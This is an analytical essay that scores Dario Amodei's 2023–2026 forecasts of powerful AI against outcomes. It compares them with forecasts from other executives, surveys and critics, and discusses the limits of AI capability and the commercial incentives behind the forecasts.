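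Models can also work unsupervised for days on tasks that a computer can check. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, before the Fermat run, set 16 agents to write a compiler from scratch. For $20,000 and without active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. This meets Amodei's example of difficult software, though other kinds of work can't be tested by running the result.

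AI is further behind at controlling physical equipment. In pre-release testing, Anthropic's newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But even the best language model still often fails to control a simulated humanoid robot, and mistakes are harder to recover from in a real laboratory than in a simulation.

Models still lack the two most demanding properties. No model has been shown to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. There is little evidence outside mathematics and programming, although Anthropic reports that its newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Models also don't operate a computer more skillfully than the most capable people. In Epoch AI's trials, models of this generation couldn't reliably make a clear chart or run a small experiment to the standard expected of an employee.

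Amodei told Patel in February that it was "very clear" the country of geniuses did not yet exist. If it did, he said, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington, though people in rural areas might not.

Amodei was right about February, but the same test may not work later. In the same conversation he predicted a "soft takeoff" with smooth progress. If AI passes his threshold in mathematics one year, in programming the next and in biology some time after that, there may never be a day when everyone learns that the country of geniuses has arrived. The Riemann proof was about as conspicuous as an intellectual achievement can be, yet Euronews still asked what it meant in the headline of *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

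### Copies that make the same mistakes

A million copies of one model have the same knowledge and blind spots, whereas a million human experts differ in training and temperament, so some of them will notice what others miss. If five advisers are each wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of each other, a majority of them is wrong only about 6 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, no matter how many such advisers are added.

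Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their output is partly random and each may have different information. But 冷眸 reports that in Anthropic's experiments, agents built on the same model varied little and tended to make the same important decisions. In some settings they all chose the same option and got in each other's way, although each choice made sense by itself. The 42 million workers may therefore be much less useful than 42 million different people for finding a new idea or catching a subtle error.

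Amodei's definition allows some variety, since groups of copies can have different specialized training. An outside check is probably a better remedy for shared errors. If every agent in the Fermat run had believed the same false statement, Lean would still have rejected a proof of it, but there is no such checker for a business plan or a medical diagnosis. Human experts aren't fully independent either, and the 34 problems in the classification had survived in a literature that about 100 mathematicians built.

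### Where more intelligence doesn't help

Another objection is that projects are often delayed by something other than a lack of intelligence. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, an engineer needs materials, and both may need permission. Amodei raised this objection himself in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

He borrowed his answer from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring another pilot adds very little. He proposed asking the same question about "marginal returns to intelligence": how much does being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He listed five things that can limit the benefit:

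- the speed of the outside world, such as how long an animal experiment takes;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where clever theories are plentiful and measurements are scarce;
- complexity that nobody can untangle, as in chaotic systems;
- human constraints, including laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

Amodei expected AI to find ways around some of these limits over time. It might develop a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. He also thought that AI that builds better AI would keep getting smarter quickly, but that the same limits would constrain its effect on the rest of science.

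He estimates that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He believes that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very skeptical that it could achieve a century of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow others. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold limit means that about a tenth of the work can't go any faster, however many geniuses are available. Getting the resulting cures to patients would take additional time.

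He gave several reasons for expecting as much as a tenfold gain. The same few researchers often make the major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so a large workforce could pursue them at the same time.

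The last reason is the most convincing. Scientists who make one great discovery get money, staff and equipment for the next, so repeated success doesn't prove that talent was the limiting factor. CRISPR is also an easy example to pick in hindsight, because people rarely list the bacterial curiosities that led to nothing useful.

The 2026 results in mathematics are weak evidence of how fast biology will progress. Mathematics needs no cells, animals or permits, and a computer can check the answer. By Amodei's own reasoning, it is among the fields where extra intelligence should help most, so he would predict fast progress there.

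### What the metaphor suggests

Millions of copies working for different customers would have no common purpose, although the word "country" suggests a single will, or at least a government. The experiments with shared budgets suggest that the copies might get in each other's way. Amodei acknowledged in January that the analogy was imperfect, because the geniuses could have a very wide range of motivations, from complete obedience to something "strange and alien". But he kept it to ask what such a country might do to others, a question that matters most if the copies act together.

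The word "genius" can mislead, because it suggests someone who is good at nearly everything, at least within a field. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A human mathematician who had helped to find such a proof could normally explain the main idea at a blackboard.

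Amodei told Patel that the frontier was "a little bit uneven", and he expects broader training to improve the weak areas as it has before. Whether it will depends partly on whether intelligence is mostly one general ability or a collection of separate ones. If it is mostly one ability, whatever makes a model better at mathematics should eventually make it better at explaining mathematics too. If the abilities are separate, some could lag for years while others improve quickly. Amodei mentioned this dispute in a footnote to his 2024 essay and left it "for another time".

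## Amodei's forecasts from 2023 to 2026 and how they fared

Amodei's forecasts whose dates have passed were mostly right about what AI would be able to do. The best known, about computer code, came true at Anthropic but not as widely as he had predicted. He also expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a deadline about four months away, and that forecast will probably turn out wrong. The keynote gave no date, although he had given a fairly precise one days earlier.

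### What he forecast and when

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, an August 2023 interview, Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He thought that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even to someone who talked to it for an hour. He said the main thing that could prevent this was a deliberate slowdown for safety by companies or governments. He also warned that such a model might not change the economy much or take over AI research. To speed up research, he said, AI has to help the thousand best experts, and it "doesn't matter" whether it beats the average human at every task. The keynote's threshold, most humans at most things, is lower than the one he dismissed as irrelevant to speeding up research.

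Amodei first put a date on powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a single sentence, he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, and he gave no probability. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* took this as an admission that he had no clear timeline. The next month, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he was running out of convincing reasons it wouldn't happen in the next few years. He was surer about the hardware. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that within two to three years clusters of chips would be large enough to run millions of copies of a model, whether or not models were that powerful by then.

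In early 2025, he and Anthropic gave four versions of the date in about seven weeks. Windows Central quotes him as saying at Davos in January that he didn't know whether it would be 2027 but doubted it would take much longer. The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025) made the date firmer than he had and lowered the threshold from his "almost everything" to "most tasks". In February, Anthropic published his statement on the Paris summit, which added an outer limit of 2030.

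On March 6, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. Anthropic wrote that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027, but also stated flatly that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Its definition is a little easier to meet than the essay's, because it requires AI to match Nobel Prize winners rather than beat them and leaves out the millions of copies. Four days later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei gave a range of two to four years, with 70 or 80 percent confidence. He also made his forecast about code there.

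At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he answered that he didn't think it would be "that far off". He could easily see AI taking a few years to reach the level he had predicted, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

The table lists these forecasts and his later ones, with the outcomes as of December 2026.

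| Date and occasion | Words | Threshold | Confidence | Window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023, Patel | "could happen in two or three years" | Seems well educated for an hour | "Could" | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | True |
| Oct 2024, Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026" | Powerful AI | None | 2026 or later | Open, with no deadline |
| Nov 2024, Lex Fridman Podcast | "certainly within two to three years" | Clusters that can run millions of copies | "Certainly" | Nov 2026 to Nov 2027 | Roughly on course |
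| Jan 2025, Davos | "I don't know if it'll be 2027" | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | Not "a whole bunch longer" | 2027 or somewhat later | Open |
| Feb 2025, Paris | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | Country of geniuses | "Almost certainly" by 2030 | 2026 to 2030 | Open |
| Mar 6, 2025, submission | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Powerful AI, slightly lower bar | "Could", but "will" by Jan 2029 | Late 2026 to Jan 2029 | Open |
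| Mar 10, 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | "two years, three years, maybe four years" | As intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | 70 or 80 percent | Mar 2027 to Mar 2029 | Open |
| Same event | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Lines of code | "I think" | June to Sept 2025 | True at Anthropic, false in general |
| Same event | "essentially all of the code" | Lines of code | "May" | By Mar 2026 | True for some programmers, false in general |
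| Jan 2026, Davos | "six to 12 months away" | Most or all of a software engineer's work | "Might" | July 2026 to Jan 2027 | "All" is false so far, "most" is open |
| Jan 2026, Amodei's essay | "as little as 1–2 years away" | Powerful AI | "Decent chance" | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 | Open |
| Same essay | "only 1–2 years away" | AI builds its successor by itself | "May" | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 | Open |
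| Feb 2026, Patel | "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | Country of geniuses | 50/50 | Feb 2027 to Feb 2029 | Open |
| Same interview | "I'm at 90% on that" | Country of geniuses within ten years | 90 percent | By Feb 2036 | Open |
| Same interview | "within the next year or two" | Models that keep learning on the job | "Good chance" | Feb 2027 to Feb 2028 | Open |
| Feb 19, 2026, keynote | "only a small number of years" | Most humans at most things | None | No end date | Depends on the reading |
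| June 2026, Amodei's essay | "for only a year or two longer" | Powerful AI | "Likely" if the scaling laws hold | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Open |

### The well-educated human and the biological threat

The 2023 forecast about conversation came true. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, participants held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a model at the same time, then picked which one was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, 73 percent of the time. Five minutes is much less than an hour, but models improved a great deal over the following year. In February 2026 Patel, who had asked the original question, told Amodei he had been right.

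Patel was still unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 not to assume this. The same caution applies to the keynote, since AI could surpass most humans at most things and still change little about many offices.

Amodei's forecast about biological attacks from the same summer is harder to score. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that models might be able to enable large-scale attacks in two to three years, and he explained to Patel that he meant a substantial risk, perhaps 50-50, rather than a certainty. In March 2025 he said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's corresponding danger level that year. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections for that level, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached it. The timing fits both forecasts,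 but the assessment came from the company Amodei runs, which did not say that the model had definitely reached the level.

### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90 percent of the code. He expected this in three to six months, which meant between June and September 2025. He didn't limit the claim to Anthropic or to AI companies.

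In February 2026 he told Patel that this had happened "at least at some places", meaning Anthropic and many people who use its models. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it had been eleven. This small error would move the end of the forecast's window from September 2025 to as late as December.

The forecast was reasonably accurate for Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for the company's products, including its models. That report came four months after the forecast period ended, so the evidence that Anthropic reached 90 percent on time is mainly Amodei's word.

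Elsewhere the forecast failed. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, estimated in April 2025 that AI had written perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief said that AI agents wrote about half of Google's code. Google builds leading models and has a strong incentive to use them. If AI wrote only half of its code five months after the deadline, AI can hardly have written 90 percent of the world's code by September 2025. Amodei himself made a weaker claim in June 2026, when he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a smaller share at a much smaller group of firms.

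His defense is that people misunderstood what he was forecasting. He described to Patel a series of milestones that are "worlds apart":

1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90 percent of engineering tasks from start to finish.
4. AI does all of today's engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

Amodei later said he had forecast that AI would write the lines of code, but people thought he meant that companies would no longer need 90 percent of their engineers. The 2025 transcript supports this account. In the same answer as the forecast, he said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, how it should work with existing code, and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such work remained, but added that AI would eventually take over these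 "little islands" too.

That answers the objection that the forecast failed because software engineers still have jobs, but not the simpler one that people were still writing most of the code at most companies in September 2025.

Amodei thinks that demand for engineers will eventually fall by 90 percent, but he gave no date, so nobody can score that forecast. He did give a timeline for engineering tasks, saying at Davos in January 2026 that models might be doing most or all of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. Less than a month later he told Patel that end-to-end coding would take one or two years. He may not have changed his mind, because he said in the interview that he was deliberately making weaker claims than he believed.

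The period covered by Amodei's Davos forecast ends in January 2027. Google still has people review AI's changes to its code, and on the FrontierCode test a maintainer would accept the best model's changes on only about half of the tasks. AI therefore doesn't yet do all of an engineer's work. It may do most of it at some companies, since neither fact shows what share of ordinary engineering tasks AI can finish without help.

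### The probabilities of February 2026

In the February interview, Patel asked Amodei why he thought AI was one year away and not ten. Amodei replied with two claims and stated his confidence in each.

The more cautious claim, which he put at 90 percent, was that a country of geniuses would exist within ten years, or by early 2036. He took off 5 percent for outside shocks and 5 percent for doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check. Only the first deduction applies to programming, which would make him about 95 percent sure of end-to-end coding by the same date. In 2019, when he first saw the effects of scaling, he had given the whole idea about a 50 percent chance. Later in the same conversation he put the ten-year claim at "99%, 95%", so his figures were approximate.

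The bolder claim was a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. That means early 2027 to early 2029. Taking the wider range, the two claims together imply these odds:

| Arrival of the country of geniuses | Probability |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 to early 2029 | 50 percent |
| Early 2029 to early 2036 | 40 percent |
| Later or never | 10 percent |

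An even chance of missing early 2029 is much more cautious than most headlines about him suggest. But he also told Patel that he had "very high conviction" of getting there within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with even odds unless "a few" means more than three.

In New Delhi, days later, Amodei gave no odds and no final date, and "a small number of years" could mean two or six. He also lowered the threshold from geniuses to most humans at most things, which AI should reach sooner. Someone who shared his hunch about the country of geniuses could have told the summit that AI would probably surpass most people at most things by 2028, a much stronger claim than the one he made. If he meant that AI would surpass the median adult, his forecast was arguably true already, and on any reading it will be several years before anyone can say that it was wrong.

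### Whether the dates keep slipping

Some of Amodei's forecasts are open to a common complaint about AI predictions, that the predicted event always stays the same number of years away. In August 2023 he suspected that AI would pass several thresholds "within a few years", including taking over research from humans and matching the average person's economic productivity. He used the same phrase about powerful AI in November 2024 and again in January 2026. On a policy page in August 2026, Anthropic still expected powerful AI "in the next few years", but defined it as smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many" fields, rather than in most fields, as Amodei's essays had.

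A fair test of the complaint requires comparing dates of the same kind, because predicting the earliest year something might happen is different from predicting the year by which it almost certainly will have happened.

| Kind of date | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest plausible arrival | 2026 (Oct 2024) | Jan 2027 to Jan 2028 (Jan 2026) | About a year later |
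| Likely range | Mar 2027 to Mar 2029 (Mar 2025) | Feb 2027 to Feb 2029 (Feb 2026) | Almost none |
| Near-certain limit | 2030 (Feb 2025) | Early 2036 (Feb 2026) | About five years later |

Amodei's likely range is the most informative of the three, and it hardly moved in eleven months. His June 2026 essay points to the earlier part of that range. His stated confidence fell from 70 or 80 percent to 50/50, yet he wrote in a footnote to his January essay that he had become more confident over time. He may have meant the 2025 figure more as the odds that progress would continue than as the odds on those particular years, since the alternative he described was that the technology might stop where it was.

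Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has moved later by about as much time as has passed. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, citing his essay "Machines of Loving Grace". That essay had given 2026 as the earliest date, which was also one to two years away when he wrote it. Some movement is unavoidable, because the earliest possible date for something that hasn't happened can't be in the past. But if he is still saying "as little as 1–2 years" in 2028, it will be fair to complain that his forecast keeps moving.

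The date by which Amodei was nearly certain powerful AI would arrive changed most, though the two figures are hard to compare. Patel had asked about ten years, and Amodei might have given nearly the same probability for five. His 50/50 hunch suggests he would have given a lower one. Suppose the probability that powerful AI has arrived rises from 50 percent in early 2029 to 90 percent in early 2036, with the same chance each year that it arrives if it hasn't already. The probability by the end of 2030 is then about 68 percent, which is closer to "probably" than to the "almost certainly" of the Paris statement.

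### A firmer version of the 2024 essay

Much of the complaint rests on the date of late 2026 or early 2027, which Amodei never gave in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic's March 2025 announcement of its submission to the White House attributed to the essay the view that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", though the submission itself says "could". The essay says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

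Amodei himself also told Patel in February 2026 that he had said in the essay "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". He called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two. The essay contains neither the prediction nor that margin of error.

Journalists have also reported his forecasts as firmer than he made them. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to his January essay, AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. He had written that there was a "decent chance" of this, and had said he was not assuming it would definitely happen. Overall, Fortune judged that he had been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive and less accurate about their effects.

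Nobody can prove the 2024 sentence wrong, because it allows for almost any date from 2026 on. The firmer version will probably fail. Although AI has met parts of Amodei's definition, above all in mathematics, it would still have to become smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most other relevant fields by about March 2027. Allowing the extra year or two that he mentioned to Patel would move the deadline to 2028 or early 2029, which is also the end of the range he gave as a hunch in February.

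### Since the summit

Progress in 2026 gives little reason to move the likely range later. Amodei supported his January forecast with METR's four-hour time horizon, which had grown to about a working week by November.

He seems to have been surprised by this too. In February he told Patel that AI's exponential growth had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. But in September he called it a warning sign that "we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"*. According to the accompanying video's headline, he said he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress.

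If AI companies took Amodei's advice, his forecasts could fail for the reason he gave in 2023, a deliberate slowdown for safety. His own company, Anthropic, has shown no sign of slowing down so far, and METR found that its progress had sped up.

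## What other forecasters expected and how far to trust a company head

Some AI executives at the summit were bolder than Amodei, and others were more cautious. Forecasters outside the companies mostly gave later dates than his, but many of them were predicting when AI would meet a more demanding standard, and lately they have underestimated AI more often than overestimated it. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to expect somewhat later dates than he gave, but not to ignore his forecast.

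### Altman, Hassabis and Sikka in New Delhi

Sam Altman made a bolder forecast on the same day. New Kerala quotes him saying that OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". If so, he said, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them by the end of 2028. *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres* (Sharma, 2026) quotes him adding that "we could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration".

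Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at almost everything, so Altman's threshold was well above "most humans at most things". His claim about data centers is harder to judge because it is about a total, and he gave no unit for measuring it. If a million copies of a model do the work of 42 million people, as in the earlier calculation, about 86 million copies would match the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. No copy would have to be better than an ordinary worker, so the claim could come true mainly because companies had built enough data centers.

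Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave later dates. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying earlier that week that AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years", which means 2031 to 2034. The same article rounds this to the end of the decade, which is before his range begins. Outlook Business' *AGI among Most Momentous Periods in Human History, Requires Careful Navigation* (2026) quotes him as saying "maybe within the next five years".

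Hassabis also set a high bar for AGI. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he defined it as a system with the full range of cognitive abilities and proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a model that knows only the physics of 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis and Amodei could both be right, since AI might surpass most people at most things in 2028 and still fail the Einstein Test until 2033. It is harder for Hassabis and Altman both to be right, because superintelligence can hardly arrive several years before AGI.

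Vishal Sikka, a former head of Infosys who now runs the AI company Vianai, was more reserved. The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) reports that he thinks AI must overcome its hallucinations (confident false statements) and its lack of real-world understanding before businesses get its full value. But he also described a developer who had used AI to rebuild a large public service alone in 14 days, when the original had taken 15 people nine months. That is a nearly 300-fold reduction in labor, far more than any controlled trial has found, though copying a finished system is easier than designing the first one.

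### What surveys and panels asked

AI researchers as a group have expected a much longer wait. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports that the median researcher in a 2023 survey gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The median a year earlier was 2060. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defines the term as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

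Other participants in the 2023 survey estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers whose answers depend this much on the wording probably don't have a firm view of the date.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. Panelists considered a commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a human.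 The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Headlines tend to leave out the condition that it happens at all. An 80 percent chance that it ever happens, combined with an even chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050. On the experts' figures, the overall chance doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2057.

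The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects a much earlier date. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, and it has revised its dates several times since. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that AI was progressing 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

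On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

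Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. They had also felt somewhat more confident that month because three methods of forecasting the automated coder gave similar dates, but the methods evidently shared a mistake. The November revision is also less independent of Amodei than it looks, because it rests largely on data from his company, most of which the public can't see.

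| Forecaster | When | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Feb 2026 | Data centers hold most of the world's intellectual capacity | "Could" happen by the end of 2028 |
| Hassabis | Feb 2026 | AI has the full range of cognitive abilities | "Maybe" 2031 to 2034 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50 percent by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50 percent by 2116 |
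| Expert panel | Apr–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | 80 percent by 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
| Superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same | 80 percent by 2100, with a median of 2047 if it happens |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best human ones without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

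Most of these dates can't be compared with the keynote's, or with each other. An AI could do better than the median professional at most paid mental work in 2028, as the practitioner reading requires, and still not meet the expert panel's standard for decades because it was only average in a few occupations. The best-known question about general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus requires a machine that can assemble a model car, so its date depends on progress in robotics. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, so nobody will be able to score that prediction fairly.

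Amodei and the panel's experts disagree about how likely the country of geniuses is. He gives it a 90 percent chance by early 2036, whereas they gave their version, which is no harder to reach, only about 20 percent by 2039.

### Who has been more accurate

Outside forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

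AI's progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

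Todd compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company heads were mostly a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader who took the company heads' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. If the same ratio holds over longer periods, which is uncertain, Amodei's hunch of one to three years becomes one to nine years, or early 2027 to early 2035.

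*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, gives a less favorable count. By September, the website had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as misses, including Amodei's forecast about 90 percent of code. All four predicted too much too soon. The two results are compatible, because the website collects the most publicized predictions, while Todd mostly scored test results and revenue. Five predictions is also a very small sample. Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, but the dates and scores he cites are easy to check.

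### The case against language models

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This contradicts Amodei's view that new methods matter little, but it doesn't rule out his dates, since companies also change their approaches.

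Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that aims to build "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. He argues that text, which language models learn from, contains too little of what people know about the world. By his rough estimate, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. If he is right, language models may remain poor at physical work for a long time. That would not contradict Amodei's keynote claim, which covers only cognitive capabilities.

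LeCun also argued that errors make long answers unreliable, but the results of 2026 have undercut this argument. If each token has a small, independent chance e of ruining an answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in 10,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost never. Yet Claude agents wrote 13 million correct lines in the Fermat project. An error doesn't have to ruin the answer if an agent can find and fix it. The argument still applies to some extent where nothing checks the work, as when GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery.

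The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data, and that AI needs explicit symbolic reasoning as well. He announced in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which was wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. But the largest proofs of 2026 relied on Lean, a symbolic program, so Marcus can reasonably count them as a success for combining neural networks with symbolic systems.

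Marcus has also made a testable forecast. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task was to formalize written mathematical proofs, which AI did on a huge scale in 2026. Marcus could still win, because the list also includes writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality scientific discovery.

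Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that language models are the way to build AI that surpasses most humans, though he doesn't doubt that it can be built. In his view, an intelligent system should learn throughout its life from the consequences of its own actions, while a language model mainly learns what a person would say. Models have now proved theorems that no person had proved, so they do more than imitate people. But they still don't keep what they learn from one task to the next, so the year's results have weakened Sutton's argument less than those of the other two critics. Hassabis made the same complaint at the summit, saying that today's systems are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science, medicine, drug discovery* (2026).

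### Whether the forecast is marketing

The case for discounting Amodei's forecast is that Anthropic stood to gain if people believed it. Anthropic was selling agents in India that week, and a customer who expects agents to outdo most employees within a few years has a reason to sign a contract now. The company went public nine months later, and investors will pay more for shares in a company they believe is about to build a country of geniuses. If the forecast proves wrong, the sales and the share offering will already have happened.

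All of this could be true even if Amodei is sincere. Someone who thought powerful AI was 50 years away would probably not have founded Anthropic, so AI companies tend to be led by people who already expected it soon. His sincerity is therefore only weak evidence that he is right.

But Amodei does know things that outsiders don't. The AI Futures Project dates the first internal use of Mythos Preview at Anthropic to February 24, five days after the keynote. The public learned of the model on April 7. Amodei had probably seen early results when he spoke, and METR later found that, at 80 percent reliability, the model could handle tasks about twice as long as the best model it had measured before could. That kind of knowledge is a good guide to the next few months but a much weaker one to 2028, for which he depends on the same trends as everyone else.

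Inside access to the models can also mislead. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as fast at coding. In August, Kokotajlo, the most optimistic forecaster in his group, used that survey along with other evidence and estimated a factor of two.

Amodei's defenders point out that he warns people about his own product. In September he wrote that "building it too fast is reckless", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026) reported that he then told CNN he agreed more than he disagreed with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher and critic of the company. Few companies advertise this way, but a warning that AI could replace office staff may attract employers, and a general slowdown would hurt a leading company less than rivals trying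 to catch up. The warnings would be better evidence of his beliefs if Anthropic had slowed down on its own.

A stronger reply is that many people below the chief executives share the belief. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Many of them presumably have a financial interest because they own shares in their employers, but they were asking for something that could make those shares worth less. The statement supports Amodei's urgency more than his timeline, because it gives no date.

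### Why Anthropic didn't buy more computing power

A company's spending can be better evidence of its beliefs than a speech. In February, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was spending less on compute than some of its competitors if a country of geniuses might be a year or two away and would be worth trillions of dollars.

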